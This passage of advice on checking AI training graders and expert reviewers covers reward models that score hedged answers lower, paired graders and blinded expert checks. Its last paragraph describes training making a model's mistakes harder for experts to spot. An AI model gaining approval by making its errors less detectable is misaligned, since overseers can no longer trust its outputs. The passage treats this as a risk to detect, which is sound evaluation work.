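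A grader used in training should not decide the result, and a new grader needs checking too. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to answers and scored them with five reward models. All five scored a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with the hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Any of these models would penalise a policy for the hedging its developers had worked to teach it. It is safer to use two graders from different model families and have people judge the answers on which the graders disagree.

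The people who check the answers should be experts in the subject, with access to sources and no short time limit. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from three to five people working without a time limit, which is a reasonable approach to follow. Many projects could afford to have experts check a few hundred answers, with a mix of some chosen at random, some that the graders disagreed about, and some with errors that the developer has already confirmed. The experts shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and they should mark the exact sentence that is wrong.

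The confirmed errors can also be used to check the experts. If the experts miss a larger share of the trained model's errors than of the original model's, then training has made the model's mistakes harder to spot, and the experts' approval of its other answers shouldn't count as evidence that it is more truthful.
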